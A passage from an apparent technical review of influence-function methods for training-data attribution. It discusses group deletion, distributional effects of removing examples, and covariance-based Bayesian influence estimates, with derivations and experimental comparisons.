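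Deleting a group of examples makes the effect easier to detect. If 100 examples push the loss in the same direction, their joint effect is roughly 100 times as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes 1/10,000 as many runs. In a random group, many effects cancel and the joint effect typically grows with the square root of the group's size, so deleting 100 examples reduces the number of runs only by a factor of 100. But deleting a group also increases the linearisation error and adds interactions between its members. Accurate predictions for groups therefore don't establish that the estimate for each pair is right, and inaccurate predictions may come from adding the estimates up, even if each one is right.

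### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models and predict how it changes when we delete a. They train several models on the full data, then shift each model's parameters by an estimate computed for that model, which is $\frac1N H^{-1}g_a$ under the influence formula. The shifted models approximate a sample of models trained without a.

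Within each run, influence is still the product of two residuals and a similarity, but all three vary between runs. The average influence is the average of $r_ar_bh_{ab}$, which generally differs from the product of the three averages.

The change in the average loss can also miss part of an example's effect. If $m$ is the loss on b in one run and $d$ is its predicted change, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(m+d)-\operatorname{Var}(m)\approx2\operatorname{Cov}(m,d).$$

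Deleting example a makes the runs disagree more if it raises the loss most in the runs where the loss is already high, even if the average change is zero. In a small artificial regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one example whose removal shifted the average prediction most and another whose removal mainly made the predictions more uncertain. The second stood out only when they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction. But in a broader comparison, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

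They also justify influence functions without assuming a convex loss. Suppose the learning rate decays at a suitable rate, training converges quickly enough to a local minimum, and a's gradient has no component in the directions where the training loss is flat. Then the unrolled derivative approaches the influence formula with a pseudo-inverse, plus a part in the flat directions that depends on the course of training. In their Concrete experiment, the gradient of the measured output had almost no component in those directions, so the extra part hardly mattered. If training ends at a saddle point, where some curvature is negative, they expect the derivative to diverge.

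This fits the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed. Their models started from intermediate checkpoints and their parameters were still changing, so the conditions for convergence may not have held.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also study a distribution of models, but they sample it around a single trained network. Give each training loss a weight $\beta_i$, equal to 1 at first, and choose parameters with probability proportional to

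$$\exp\left(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\right).$$

The second term keeps the samples near the trained parameters. We want to know how the average loss on b changes with a's weight. The derivative of the log probability with respect to $\beta_a$ is $-\ell_a$ plus the average of $\ell_a$, so differentiating the average of $\ell_b$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\ell_b]}{\partial\beta_a}=-\mathbb E\left[\ell_b\,(\ell_a-\mathbb E[\ell_a])\right]=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_a,\ell_b).$$

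Removing example a lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect on the loss of example b is the covariance of the two losses. If the same parameter changes tend to raise both losses, training on a was helping to reduce the loss on b.

The covariance is the loss kernel that Adam and colleagues used. Setting τ = N in its earlier approximation gives $\frac1N g_b^\top(H+\frac\gamma N I)^{-1}g_a$, which is influence with damping γ/N. Kreer and colleagues likewise show that damped influence is the leading term of their measure and that the damping vanishes as the dataset grows.

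The remaining terms do not split in the same way. In least squares with γ = 0, the covariance is exactly

$$r_ar_bh_{ab}+\tfrac12h_{ab}^2.$$

The second term contains no residuals. It appears because a also limits the spread of the sampled parameters, so deleting it makes the predictions for b more variable and raises b's average loss. Two examples that the model fits perfectly have no influence on each other, but their covariance can still be positive. For points 3 and 4 of the five-point regression, the extra term raises the estimate from 0.087 to 0.098. The covariance is the same whichever point we delete, whereas the exact removal effects are 0.245 and 0.133.

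Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by running gradient descent with added random noise, and they record every loss along the way. This avoids inverting a matrix and works for any differentiable network, so it can cover the attention layers that EK-FAC leaves out. EK-FAC takes less computation when many queries share its initial fit, while sampling is better suited to a few queries or to influence between individual tokens. But sampling a deep network properly is difficult, and the usual guarantees of convergence may not hold. There is also no established way to choose γ or the temperature, which sets how far the samples spread, although both help define what the method measures.

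In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, losses were most strongly correlated between related tokens, such as "She" and its French translation "elle", or "3" and "three". For photographs, the method often picked out the same training images as EK-FAC. These comparisons show that the scores are plausible, but none involved deleting training examples and retraining the model.

Kreer and colleagues also ran retraining experiments and report that their scores matched and often beat strong approximations of influence. They evaluate these predictions with the linear datamodeling score, which depends only on rankings. A high score is evidence that the summed covariances rank groups correctly, but it doesn't show whether the covariance for a single pair has the right size.
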